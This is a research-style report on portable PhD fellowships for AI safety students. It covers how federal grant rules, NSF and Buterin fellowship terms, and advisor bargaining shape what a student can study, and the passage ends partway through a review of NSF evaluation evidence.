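# Portable AI safety fellowships and PhD students' choice of advisor and university

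## What is a portable fellowship, and how does PhD funding usually tie a student to an advisor?

A portable fellowship funds a PhD student at a university the student chooses, within the funder's rules. It normally pays a stipend (a living allowance) and some or all of the tuition. Most PhD students in the sciences live on money that somebody else controls, such as a professor's research grant or a department's teaching budget. A student with a portable fellowship brings the money, so the advisor (the professor who supervises the research) does not have to find it.

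Several funders have made such awards to students who want to do AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The funders hoped the awards would let students work on safety even under professors who had no money for it. How much difference this could make depends on what students must do in return for ordinary funding.

### Research assistants, teaching assistants and fellows

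A research assistantship is a paid post on a project that the advisor's grant supports. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) lists typical duties such as reviewing literature, building datasets, analyzing results and drafting manuscripts. The advisor decides what the student works on during those hours. This often suits them both, because the student's thesis grows out of the same project, but it is a problem for a student who wants a different topic.

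In a teaching assistantship, the department pays the stipend, and the student grades papers or leads classes in exchange. The department controls those hours. The student's research isn't tied to a grant, so in principle the thesis can be about anything a professor will agree to supervise, but teaching leaves less time to write it.

A fellowship pays the student to study and do research, usually with no work owed in return. The student still needs an advisor but doesn't have to put grant work or teaching first. One possible drawback is that fellows may miss the training that research assistants get from working closely with a professor. Graddy-Reed and colleagues considered this concern, but in their data fellows were more likely to publish with their advisors.

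Assistantships are the usual form of funding in the United States. Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite a 2018 federal survey in which 36 percent of science and engineering students were funded by research assistantships and 21 percent by teaching assistantships. These figures are old and don't show that many students change funding sources during a degree.

### Why a grant restricts the topic

An advisor may like a student's idea but turn it down because there is no lawful way to pay for it. The US federal government funded 53 percent of basic research at American universities in 2015, according to Graddy-Reed and colleagues. Under the *Cost Principles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a university may charge a cost to a federal grant only if the cost is necessary and reasonable for that grant's work and "allocable" to it, which roughly means that the grant pays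 in proportion to the benefit it gets. If a cost benefits two projects, the university must split it between them where it can work out the shares. It may not cover a shortfall in one federal grant by charging that grant's costs to another. If the government disallows a charge, the university must refund it with interest.

Another section, eCFR's *Scholarships, student aid costs, and tuition remission*, applies the principle to students. A grant may cover a student's pay and tuition only if the student "is conducting activities necessary to the Federal award", and the payment must depend explicitly on that work. The tuition is legally pay, and Kansas State University reports it on the student's tax form as compensation for services, according to its *Tuition charges on federally funded research accounts*. A professor cannot get around the rule by renaming the assistantship a fellowship, because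 a federal grant may fund fellowships only when the grant's purpose is training and the agency has approved the cost.

If a professor's only grant is for software that reads medical scans, the professor cannot use it to pay a student to study whether language models mislead their users, because that work does not contribute to the grant's project. If the student divided their time equally between the two projects, the grant could cover half the cost, and the other half would have to come from another source.

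The rule is often less restrictive in practice. Many grants for basic research describe their aims broadly, and a professor with money for work on reliable machine learning could use it for a good deal of AI safety research. An assistantship also rarely takes up the whole working week, and the student may have some say over the remaining hours. Companies and private foundations set their own conditions, which are sometimes very loose. The rule therefore most restricts a student whose topic is far from anything the advisor has already promised to a funder.

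The cost principles do not apply to federal fellowships, so a fellow's time does not have to benefit any project. This is the legal basis for the freedom these awards offer.

### What "portable" covers

Virginia Tech's *Portable Fellowships* treats the term as another name for external fellowships, meaning those that an organization outside the university pays for, and adds that they often let the recipient choose a university and a program. An external fellowship isn't always portable, though, because an outside funder might pay only for a place at one named university. Outside money can also carry obligations. Virginia Tech's list of examples includes a US defense program with "Scholarship for Service" in its title.

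Portability covers choices that a student makes at different times: which university to enroll at, which advisor to work with there, and whether to move later. A funder may be flexible about one and strict about another. The funder also can't guarantee any of these choices, because a university still has to admit the student and a professor still has to agree to supervise.

The standard example is the Graduate Research Fellowship of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds basic research. The fellowship dates from 1952 and has supported more than 70,000 people. The current call for applications (NSF, 2026) offers three years of funding, which the fellow can spread over five years. Each funded year provides a $37,000 stipend for the student and $16,000 for the university in place of tuition and fees, so a full award is worth $159,000. The stipend and the allowance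 are the same as in the 2023 call, *Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)* (NSF, 2023). NSF expects to make about 1,500 awards. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reported in August that this is down from a record of nearly 2,600 in 2026.

Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply for this fellowship, and they must do so before graduate school or in their first year. They must also study in the United States. The fellowship's portability therefore doesn't help a foreign student, or an American who wants to work with a professor in Britain.

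Applicants for NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship name a university on the form, but winners can name a different one when they accept the award, according to the *Graduate Research Fellowship Program Administrative Guide* (2024). Students are responsible for getting admitted, and NSF requires them to have a confirmed place in a graduate program by the deadline for accepting the award.

NSF fellows do not need the agency's approval to change advisors. This rule was in the 2024 guide and seems to still apply, although NSF replaced that guide the following year. *NSF GRFP* (Matthews, 2026), a set of questions and answers for fellows at the Georgia Institute of Technology, confirms that changing advisors or laboratories does not by itself affect the funding, although the student must follow the department's procedures. The advisor still has some power, because each year the fellow must submit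 a report with a form on which the advisor confirms satisfactory progress, and NSF can end the fellowship if progress is unsatisfactory. At Georgia Tech, a university official may sign the form for a fellow who is between advisors.

A fellow has more freedom to choose a research topic than a student funded by a grant. The fellow must start in the broad field named in the application, but can ask NSF to approve a different one after the first year. Changing subfields requires only the consent of the university's fellowship official. Computer science counts as a single field, so a student who moved from computer vision to AI safety would probably need only that consent. NSF excludes research expressly meant to bring about specific policies, which might rule out some work on AI governance.

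The current call allows a transfer to another university once the fellow has completed the first fellowship year. Other NSF documents are less strict. *GRFP Top Tips*, a short NSF guide from 2023, lets fellows request a transfer at any point in the year, and the 2024 guide has a procedure for mid-year moves, which both universities and NSF must approve. NSF's *GRFP Webinar* (2026) still lists a change of institution among the requests fellows can make, and one of its practice cases is a student who plans to move a month into the fellowship year. On a cautious reading, a fellow should expect to stay for the first year and can apply to move after that. Under the 2024 guide, if the fellow leaves after six months or more, the old university keeps the whole $16,000 for that year and the new one gets nothing towards tuition until the next year.

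The largest limit on this freedom is probably that the stipend runs out before the PhD is finished. American PhDs commonly take five years or longer, and NSF pays for three. In the other two years of the fellowship period, which NSF calls "reserve" years, the student is still a fellow but gets no stipend and needs other support, typically an assistantship. A student who spent three years on a topic that none of the advisor's grants could support may then need a grant that covers it, with the thesis half written.

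During the paid years, universities can add their own restrictions to NSF's. The 2024 guide lets fellows do a reasonable amount of teaching or research assistance without asking NSF, but fellows who accept a second federal stipend must give up the fellowship stipend for that time. Georgia Tech's stricter *2026 NSF GRFP Administrative Guide* (Matthews, 2026) bars fellows from holding a research or teaching assistantship while drawing the stipend, except for one semester of teaching if their degree requires it.

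### What a student costs

A fellowship that provides $53,000 a year often saves an advisor more than that. If the advisor hired the same student from a federal grant, the university would add a percentage to the student's wages for overhead, such as buildings and administration, while NSF allows no overhead on its fellowships. At a 50 percent overhead rate, $37,000 in wages would cost the grant $55,500, and $16,000 in tuition would bring the year's total to $71,500, before health insurance and other benefits. This total is only illustrative, because overhead rates, stipends and tuition charges vary a good deal between universities.

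A fellow still costs the university money. The university must absorb any tuition above $16,000. Georgia Tech also makes up the difference where a department's standard stipend is higher than NSF's, and it subsidizes fellows' health insurance, which NSF does not pay for. The insurance subsidy is about $2,800 per student at Georgia Tech's published rates for 2026–27.

### When outside money can decide admission

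Whether a fellowship can get a student through the door depends on how a country joins admission to funding.

American science departments generally offer admission and funding together. They admit about as many students as they can support, and pay for them with a mix of assistantships and fellowships. In some departments, a committee picks the students, who find advisors after they arrive. In others, a particular professor has to want the applicant and commit grant money. In either kind of department, outside funding is unlikely to get a weak applicant admitted, but it can help a strong applicant whose chosen professor has no money left, if the news comes in time. NSF announces its awards in early April, when most departments have already made their offers and students are about to choose among them. An NSF fellowship therefore affects which offer a student accepts, and which advisor later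 takes the student, more than whether the student gets an offer. Students who apply and win during the first year of the PhD have already been admitted, so the award can't affect that decision.

British universities often decide on admission and funding separately. A department may offer a place without funding once it judges an applicant good enough and finds a willing supervisor (the British word for advisor). The applicant then competes for a studentship (a British PhD grant) or pays privately. Outside funding can therefore determine whether an admitted student is able to enroll, provided the award is large enough. A stipend with a modest tuition allowance may not be enough for students from abroad, whose fees are usually much higher.

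In much of continental Europe, including the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, PhD students are employees, as are many in Germany. The university or institute advertises a job, often on a project it has already defined, and the PhD place comes with the job. A fellowship does little to help a candidate get one of these jobs, since they already come with a salary. It can sometimes pay for a position that nobody has advertised, but a professor must agree to host the student and the university must accept the arrangement. Acceptance isn't automatic, because local rules or pay agreements may require an employment contract, and a foreign stipend may not cover its cost.

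## What do AI safety fellowships require of the advisor and the university?

NSF lets its fellows study AI safety but doesn't require it. Funders who want safety research in particular need a way to get it, and three of them have taken different approaches.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, started the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in 2021. The fellowship requires the student's advisor to agree to the research. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship from 2018 to 2022 and seems to have relied on picking students who cared about AI's long-term effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, requires its fellows to work on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate.

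The table compares the terms from the last round in which each program offered a stipend.

| | Buterin fellowship | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Cooperative AI fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | November 2025 | October 2021 | November 2025 |
| Money | $40,000 stipend in the US, UK and Canada; tuition and fees; $10,000 research fund | $40,000 stipend; tuition and fees; $10,000 a year for research | Up to $40,000 a year for living costs, for the strongest candidates only |
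| Length | Five years, with possible extension | Up to five years, with possible renewal | Up to three years |
| University | Any country | Any country | Any accredited university |
| Can students apply before admission? | Yes | Yes, judging by the deadline | Yes |
| Advisor's promise | Must confirm support for the student's safety research | No known requirement | No known requirement |
| If the advisor changes | New advisor must give the same confirmation | No known rule | No known rule |
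| If the topic changes | Must still be existential safety | Fellow's own judgment, within AI | Must still be cooperative AI |
| December 2026 | Closed while the institute reassesses it | No new class since 2022 | Open, but without a stipend |

### What the money covers

The Buterin fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. In the US, UK and Canada, the stipend totals $200,000 over the five years, compared with $159,000 for an entire three-year NSF award. The institute adjusts the stipend to local conditions in other countries. The two extra years probably matter more than the extra money, because a Buterin fellow who finishes in five years may never need an assistantship. The university also has no tuition shortfall to cover.

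The institute adds a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. The *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) for the first round, from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists this as $10,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy's terms were nearly the same, but fellows who were partway through a PhD got fewer years of funding. Payments stopped at the end of the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), so a student who won the fellowship in the third year would have had three years of money. The following year's call added the possibility of renewal (Bergal, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021).

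Open Philanthropy's budget per fellow fell from roughly $290,000 in 2019 (about $2.3 million for eight fellows) to about $167,000 in 2022 ($1.84 million for eleven). This was partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows, and another, Adam Gleave, was already in the fifth year of the PhD.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has offered less with each fellowship round. In the first, with a deadline in October 2024, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition, for the whole PhD. In the second, the foundation kept the $40,000 maximum but reserved it for "exceptional candidates", limited it to three years and dropped tuition.

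The $40,000 was also a ceiling on the student's total stipend. The foundation paid a top-up on whatever stipend the student already received from the university or another funder. In its example, a student who already had $25,000 would get another $15,000. If that $25,000 came from an advisor's federal grant, the student would have more to live on but would still have to do the same work for the grant. A student with no stipend could get the full $40,000 but would need another way to cover tuition, which assistantships in the United States often pay.

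### Applying before there is a university

Students can apply for a Buterin fellowship while still applying to PhD programs, and the institute refunds shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five programs. In the first round, it also invited shortlisted applicants to an information session about places in academia where they could work. Both measures help students look at more universities, though the session may also have steered applicants towards groups the institute already knew.

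Buterin fellowship offers come too late to change many American admission decisions. Granted AI, a grant-search site that reproduces the text of the 2025 call, lists the end of March 2026 as the latest date for fellowship offers. That is only slightly earlier than NSF's announcement, so a Buterin fellowship, like NSF's, is more likely to help a student choose between admission offers than to help them get one.

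For the same admission season, the Cooperative AI Foundation aimed to decide by the end of January, when an American professor might still be considering an applicant. The award was smaller, though, and the foundation paid nothing until the student enrolled. It also contacted the university to confirm the enrollment and any stipend the student already had.

Open Philanthropy accepted "incoming" students as well as current ones. The last deadline was in October, well before American departments usually make offers, so some incoming students must have applied without a confirmed place. Open Philanthropy also let Cassidy Laidlaw, who won in 2022, defer the fellowship until 2023.

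The Future of Life Institute originally intended its fellowship only for people starting a PhD in 2022, then opened it to existing students who had no other way to pay for safety work. In the 2025 round, these students had to explain why their current funding didn't allow this work. Open Philanthropy had no such requirement, and Bergal specifically invited students with other funding to apply if they liked the program's mission and community. A student whose university already paid for unrestricted research could therefore win an Open Philanthropy award but would have struggled to make a case for a Buterin one.

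### What the advisor has to agree to

Only the Buterin fellowship is known to require anything from the advisor. Under the rules that Granted AI reproduces, the student must have an advisor who can confirm to the institute that they will support the student's work on AI existential safety. If there are several advisors, all must confirm. An advisor in AI or a related field with no record in safety can qualify, because the rule covers only support for this student's work. The advisor does not have to publish on safety or contribute money.

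The rule gives every advisor a veto. If a student had one advisor who studied AI safety and another who worked on robotics and thought the safety topic was a waste of time, the student would have to persuade the second advisor or drop them to keep the fellowship.

The institute makes an exception for first-year students, who often have not settled on an advisor and in some departments spend the year in "rotations", trying out several research groups. It asks them only for an "existence proof", meaning that one professor in the department must give the confirmation.

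Buterin fellows who change advisors need a new confirmation to keep their funding. This makes the fellowship less portable than NSF's in one respect, since NSF does not have to approve a change of advisor. A fellow who falls out with an advisor has to find another who will accept the safety topic, which could be hard in a department with no other interested professors. Fellows also send the institute a progress report of about one page every summer.

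Open Philanthropy asked for letters of recommendation, and an advisor may well have written one, but recommending a student does not commit an advisor to supporting the student's topic. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 call mentions such a commitment, though both are short announcements, and the full rules may have required one. However, the five fellows whose costs Open Philanthropy shared in 2022 also held Buterin awards and presumably needed the institute's confirmation.

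The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 round required two reference letters but, as far as is known, no commitment from an advisor. Its checks with the university were about enrollment and money.

### How far the topic can move

Open Philanthropy gave fellows the most freedom. Its 2020 call was open to students interested in any AI research topic, and fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy selected them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's large-scale, long-term effects central to their research. This left room for work that few people would call safety research. The *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for the first class, in 2018, lists Noam Brown, who had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker.

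Brown's project would probably not have qualified for a Buterin fellowship on its own. The Future of Life Institute defines existential safety research as work on how AI could cause human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and on how to make that much less likely. Its examples include research on AI systems whose objectives don't reward deceiving their overseers, and interpretability research (working out what happens inside a model) that helps predict catastrophic behavior. Research that makes AI more capable in general doesn't automatically count. One of the institute's examples of such research is building agents that pursue objectives when they can see only part of their environment, which is roughly what a poker program does. Preventing crashes by self-driving cars doesn't automatically count either. Such work can qualify if the student has a coherent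 plan for applying it to existential risk, so the research statement matters a good deal.

The Cooperative AI Foundation generally doesn't fund work on aligning one AI system with one person, which rules out a large part of AI safety research. A student who wanted to study whether a language model misleads its user would have a reasonable case for a Buterin fellowship but probably not for the Foundation's. The same student could plausibly apply for either with a project on how two companies' AI agents might end up in a damaging conflict.

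Fellows can change their research plans within the field their fellowship funds. Students who applied to the Cooperative AI Foundation before enrolling had to start on the topic in their application, but the foundation would renew the award each year as long as the research stayed within cooperative AI. Under the Buterin rules, funding depends on continued work in existential safety, but apparently not on the particular project. A fellow could presumably move from interpretability to another qualifying topic if the advisor agreed to support that too.

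The Future of Life Institute has also begun to restrict what fellows do afterwards. Under a pledge in the 2025 round, fellows who take a job at certain companies within two years must donate half their gross pay to charity. The pledge covers companies that the institute considers to be racing towards human-level or superhuman AI without pushing for strong binding regulation, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

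### What is open in December 2026

None of the three programs is taking applications for a stipend. The Future of Life Institute has paused all its fellowships and accepted no applications in fall 2026, according to its *Fellowships* page. It says it is reassessing the program's direction and doesn't say when the program will resume. The pause includes the sister fellowship for PhD students working on US–China AI governance, which offered the same stipend, tuition and research fund.

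The institute lists 17 technical PhD fellows in the Buterin fellowship, eight in the class of 2022 and two or three in each class since. Open Philanthropy's program was larger, with 41 fellows across five classes and awards totaling about $8.7 million. In 2021 it had 397 applicants for what turned out to be five places. Open Philanthropy lists no class after 2022.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* is open for applications until December 20, but the fellowship no longer pays tuition or living costs. It offers $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, another $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. It lasts one year, and fellows can apply to extend it. The money could pay for experiments that an advisor's grant won't cover. The advisor or department still has to cover the student's stipend, so some students will still need an assistantship.

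AI companies also fund safety fellowships, but these may be much shorter than a PhD. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes one that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentors from the company.

The closest substitute now open is probably Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. People in any country can request money for graduate study, including a PhD, if they want a career reducing global catastrophic risks such as those from advanced AI. Applications have no deadline, and Coefficient Giving tries to review them within six weeks. Students can apply before they know where they will get in, and one application can cover several similar degree programs. Cecil Abungu used a grant from the program to support a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge.

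Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding comes with significant restrictions. Its examples of restrictions on graduate students are teaching requirements and limits on research focus. A student with an assistantship could therefore argue that its duties are a reason to fund them.

Applicants for this funding, however, propose their own budget, and there is no fixed stipend or guaranteed number of years. The funder may also change the amount or length of a grant if the student gets other income or their enrollment changes. Applicants who want to tell a professor that their whole PhD is paid for would need that written into the grant itself, and the published terms don't guarantee it.

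No multi-year, portable AI safety fellowship that pays a PhD stipend appears to be open to new applicants. Students who meet the citizenship and timing rules can still use general awards such as the NSF's.

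## How does a student's own funding change the bargain with an advisor?

A student who brings their own funding costs less to take on, and supporters of portable fellowships expect the student to get better terms in return. In a November 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, a writer using the name anon a proposed that funders pay for up to three PhD scholarships in AI safety a year. The writer argued that students with their own funding would be well placed to negotiate "the best possible supervision from the best possible school", with as much research freedom as possible.

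The Open Phil AI Fellowship was about a year old at the time, and the Buterin fellowship did not yet exist. The post drew only six comments, but they include two serious objections to the idea.

### What the argument assumes

The claim about negotiation takes up a single sentence of the post, which begins "On the face of it". It depends on several assumptions that the post leaves unstated:

- Some students who want to work on safety can't get the advisor, university or topic they want.
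- What stops them is money, rather than their academic record or the advisor's tastes.
- The advisor will agree once somebody else is paying.
- Having agreed, the advisor will let the student keep the topic.

The thread also contained a second argument for scholarships, which doesn't depend on whether the money gives students more say over what an advisor allows. Funders were already supporting master's students, independent researchers and other early-career people who wanted to reduce risks from AI. In anon a's opinion, PhD students need less supervision than these groups, produce more publishable work and are more likely to stay in the field. So if the existing grants made sense, scholarships for PhD students would too.

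### Would the student have had funding anyway?

One commenter called the claim about negotiation the key premise and doubted that a scholarship would give students much freedom, especially in the United States, where good candidates rarely go without funding. The commenter was unsure and asked people with PhDs in machine learning to reply.

The Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, tells applicants much the same thing. In *The Graduate School Application Form*, it says that no student is guaranteed funding for the whole degree, but that students in computing typically get it. The association also advises applicants not to let a slightly larger stipend affect their choice of university.

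This is a good reason to think that money seldom decides whether a strong American applicant can do a PhD in computer science, but a weaker reason to think that it seldom decides what they study. The student on the medical-imaging grant in the earlier example has funding, but can't use the hours it pays for to study whether language models mislead people.

In reply, anon a argued that funders should ask how much good it does to support one more student who has no money, however few such students there are. Finding good ones is difficult, since students whom nobody has funded may be weaker on average. The post's remedy was to fund only students admitted to a top-ten university. In the United States, where admission usually comes with funding, that would mostly select people who already had an offer of support. The remedy makes more sense in Britain, where admission often comes without funding.

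Another commenter suspected that small funders would pay for a few such students if asked. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) describes one that did so a year later. The fund, which supports work meant to improve the distant future, committed up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, for a three-year PhD at Cambridge. He planned to study how far the development of human intelligence is a guide to the development of artificial general intelligence. Ngo had applied after the deadline for university funding, so the grant let him start without waiting a year for the next chance. The fund's account mentions no supervisor who objected to the topic or turned him down, so the case isn't evidence that the funding gave him leverage over an advisor.

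The same report also describes a grant of up to $40,000 to an anonymous PhD student in technical AI safety. The student's university paid so little that the student couldn't afford a new laptop and, in the fund's view, was at greater risk of burning out. The commenter who doubted the leverage argument had suggested this kind of benefit as a better reason to fund safety PhDs. With more money, a student can live closer to the university or pay for help with time-consuming tasks, and so do more research without needing the advisor to agree to anything.

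### Does the advisor have to be interested?

The same commenter's second worry applies even to students who would have no other funding. A student usually needs a topic that excites the supervisor, because an excited supervisor gives more support.

In *The PhD Grind, and Why Research Isn't Like Sex*, computer science professor John Regehr argues that students who publish a strong paper early were usually lucky enough to be given a substantial project in a fashionable area. Regehr writes that even very talented students flounder when they have to pick a topic, and that they are right to rely on their advisors. If so, a fellow who uses the money to avoid the advisor's projects may be giving up the most useful thing the advisor offers.

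Regehr was responding to a memoir by Philip Guo, who did a PhD in computer science at Stanford from 2006 to 2012. In *PhD grind*, Guo (2012) felt very fortunate to have had so much freedom and knew students with far less. He also warned that students' experiences vary with their university, department, field and funding. *What I Learned From The Ph.d Grind* (2024), one reader's notes on the memoir, lists two lessons: a fellowship frees a student from having to work on a particular grant, but a student who wants to publish is wise to work on what interests the advisor.

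This advice comes from experience rather than research, and none of it is about AI safety. It also mostly concerns how well a PhD goes once it has started. An advisor might agree to a topic out of politeness, or because the student costs them nothing, and then do little to help with it.

Anon a answered that funders would support students who were "picking supervisors interested in safety", such as Marcus Hutter and Jacob Steinhardt. This deals with the worry about support but gives up part of the original claim. If students need an advisor who is already interested in safety, the money gets them a place with one of the professors who would have been glad to have them but couldn't pay, rather than the best supervision at the best university on whatever topic they like.

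Under this reply, how much a portable fellowship can do depends on which advisors count as interested. A mainstream advisor who has never published on safety or publicly committed to it could still be curious about a safety question and have no grant that covers it, and the fellowship could help there. If only advisors with such a record counted, the fellowship could do nothing to bring safety research into other groups. The reply rules out only advisors with no interest in the subject, and a student may not be able to tell whether an advisor is interested until they ask.

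Another exchange in the thread gives a reason not to use the Open Phil AI Fellowship to test this argument. Catherine, who worked on technical AI at Open Philanthropy, wrote that most of its fellows were not early-career safety researchers. The commenter anon a replied that the reasons for funding them must then be quite different, and left them out of the comparison.

### A worked example

The bargain is easier to follow with numbers. These are invented, and are in thousands of dollars a year.

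Suppose a student costs the advisor 100 in pay, tuition and overhead, and supervision takes time worth another 20. If the student works on the advisor's grant, the results are worth 130 to the advisor, who has promised them to a funder and needs them to win the next grant. Safety work is worth 10 to an indifferent advisor and 50 to an interested one, who would enjoy it and might get some good papers from it. Each advisor accepts an arrangement only if it leaves them better off than having no student.

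| | Without a fellowship | With a fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Grant work, either advisor | 130 − 100 − 20 = **+10** | 130 − 20 = **+110** |
| Safety work, interested advisor | 50 − 100 − 20 = **−70** | 50 − 20 = **+30** |
| Safety work, indifferent advisor | 10 − 100 − 20 = **−110** | 10 − 20 = **−10** |

Without a fellowship, both advisors will take the student only for grant work. A fellowship makes safety work worthwhile for the interested advisor. The indifferent advisor still won't take the student for safety work, because the fellowship covers the cost of the student but not the advisor's time.

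More generally, let *V* be the value of the safety work to the advisor, *C* the cost of the student and *S* the cost of supervision. An advisor who has to pay for the student will agree only if *V* is greater than *C* + *S*, which is 120 here. An advisor whose student has a fellowship will agree if *V* is greater than *S*, which is 20. The fellowship therefore changes the decision of advisors who value the work at between 20 and 120.

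This assumes that the advisor could pay for safety work if it were valuable enough. Under the federal cost rules, an advisor whose only money is a grant for something else can't, so even one who valued the work at 200 would have to refuse it unless the student had a fellowship. A fellowship may therefore make the most difference to advisors who are enthusiastic about safety work but have no suitable grant.

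The table also assumes that the fellowship pays for everything. *Fellowship Applications*, a student's guide to winning these awards, gives the example of an NSF fellow at MIT, whose advisor would otherwise typically have paid the tuition. But some awards may leave the advisor with part of the bill. In the table's example, the interested advisor breaks even on safety work if the award covers 70 of the student's cost of 100. An award of 40 would leave the advisor 30 worse off than with no student, so the advisor would still decline. A top-up that only raises the student's income doesn't reduce the advisor's costs, so it gives the student no leverage over the topic.

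The fellowship's length matters for the same reason. Suppose the PhD takes five years and the fellowship lasts three, as NSF's does. The interested advisor gains 30 in each of the first three years. If the advisor then had to pay for two more years of safety work, at a loss of 70 a year, the total would be 90 − 140 = −50. An advisor who anticipated this might refuse the student, even though the first three years were free. The student could offer to teach during the last two years or move onto the grant. A five-year award avoids the problem, and the advisor gains 150.

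### Why the advisor may still want grant work

Both advisors benefit most from a fellow who works on the grant. That is worth 110, far more than the 30 that the interested advisor gets from safety work. An advisor can therefore welcome the fellow and still press for a different topic. The fellowship makes the student more attractive to advisors, but the student still needs some way to insist on safety research.

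One way for a student to gain bargaining power is to have another professor who would take them. The advisor must then choose between a student who works on safety, worth 30, and no student, worth nothing. If nobody else would take the student, the advisor can insist on grant work and expect the student to give in.

*Funding is All You Need* is a memoir, posted on the forum LessWrong, by a student who started a PhD at Columbia in 2022. The student had a 3.3 grade average in materials engineering and no publications in computer science, and all seven universities they applied to had rejected them. In mid-April, they won an NSF fellowship and had three weeks to name a university. They emailed 45 professors of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and had nine interviews scheduled within 48 hours. By the student's account, professors who would not normally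 have considered the application were now competing for it. Two weeks later, the student accepted Columbia's offer.

So a fellowship can sometimes rescue an applicant whom departments have turned down, although that is probably rare. The award also showed professors that NSF's reviewers thought well of the applicant, so we can't separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige in this story. Four in five of the professors didn't offer an interview, and a few told the author off for trying to get around the admissions process. The author's topic was also in the professors' own field. In the interviews, professors usually explained how the proposal could fit their existing projects, as one would expect if they hoped to get a free student for work they already wanted done.

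An NSF fellow in chemistry replied to the memoir with a warning. They wanted to spend a year on a master's degree in England, but none of their preferred PhD programs would allow it. They had to enroll at their old undergraduate university about three days before the deadline and transfer later. Their funding was secure, but they had little bargaining power because the deadline was close and the request was awkward.

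A student without their own funding can still have another advisor to go to. Alex Turner began a PhD in Oregon in 2016, initially working on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner recalls deciding that being expelled would be better than missing a 2018 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley. That decision gave Turner the courage to find a new advisor who would allow work on AI safety, "funding be damned". Turner could switch because Turner was prepared to leave and another professor was willing to allow the work. A fellowship would have made leaving less risky, and might help students who are less bold, but Turner would still have needed a willing professor.

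A portable award probably gives a student less leverage in a department where many other applicants have one. If the interested advisor has room for one more person, a fellow who wants to do safety research (+30) is a better choice than a research assistant on the grant (+10), but a fellow who is happy to do grant work (+110) is better than either.

The funder can help the student by making the topic a condition of the money. Buterin fellows lose their funding if they stop working on existential safety, so they can truthfully tell an advisor that they would lose the fellowship if they agreed to do grant work. The advisor can then no longer gain 110 by having a fellowship-funded student work on the grant. The interested advisor can gain 30 by taking the student as a safety researcher, or 10 by hiring the same student from the grant, and will prefer safety. NSF fellows can usually work on safety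 if they like, but they can't make the same argument because the advisor knows their fellowship also allows grant work.

A strict condition rules out some compromises. Suppose the value of each kind of work rises in proportion to the time spent on it. The indifferent advisor would then neither gain nor lose if the fellow spent about a month of the year on grant work and the rest on safety. If the fellow spent half the year on grant work, the advisor would gain 50. A student with a flexible award could offer such a split to get into a group that would otherwise refuse them, if the funder and the university allowed it. Research doesn't divide this neatly in practice, and an advisor who agreed in return for a month of grant work might still take little interest in what the student did in the other eleven.

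### When the award changes nothing

If the department would have paid the student anyway, the fellowship doesn't change the advisor's decision. When a student has a teaching assistantship, the advisor only has to provide supervision, so the interested advisor gains 30 from safety work and the indifferent one loses 10, as they would with a fellow. The fellowship gives the student more time by removing the teaching, but it doesn't make more advisors willing to supervise safety work. It also doesn't change the advisor's decision if the student already has an unrestricted fellowship from the university.

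Research assistants may also have more freedom than the example suggests. An article in the magazine Communications of the ACM says that graduate students can generally put their research aside for a few weeks to work on a side project. It quotes the computer scientist Margo Seltzer, who tells professors that their PhD students really "work for themselves" and that a good advisor and their student will align their goals. The article acknowledges that some advisors fall short of this. A few weeks might be enough for a student to try a safety idea and show the results to an advisor, but a thesis takes years, and for that the student would need the advisor's agreement or a grant that covers the topic.

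An advisor with unrestricted money, such as a private gift, can lawfully pay for a safety student, but whether they choose to depends on how much they value the work. The interested advisor in the example values it at only 50 and would rather spend the 120 on something else, so they would take the student only with a fellowship. An advisor who valued the work at 150 would have taken the student anyway. In that case the fellowship doesn't change the student's advisor or topic, but it leaves the advisor with 100 to spend, which could pay for a second safety student.

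## Do students with portable fellowships choose their research more freely?

If outside money gives students bargaining power, fellows should have more say over their research than similar students without a fellowship. Two large studies of NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship offer evidence on this. They cover the sciences that NSF funds, from chemistry to psychology, but not AI safety, so applying their findings to safety students requires inference.

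Both studies compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed the award. NSF gives these applicants an honorable mention, which brings public recognition but no money. Most of them do a PhD anyway, often at the same universities as the fellows, with funding from assistantships or other sources.

### What fellows reported

NSF hired NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to evaluate the fellowship. Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, report a 2012 survey of people who had won a fellowship or an honorable mention between 1994 and 2011. They received replies from 7,014 fellows and 3,199 people with honorable mentions, 78 percent of those they contacted.

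Comparing fellows directly with non-fellows would be misleading, because many fellows had stronger applications. NSF's reviewers put the best applicants in a top group and the next best in a second group. NSF then gave some people in the second group a fellowship and the rest an honorable mention. Bartolone and colleagues estimated the award's effects from the second group alone, which left out about half the fellows in the survey.

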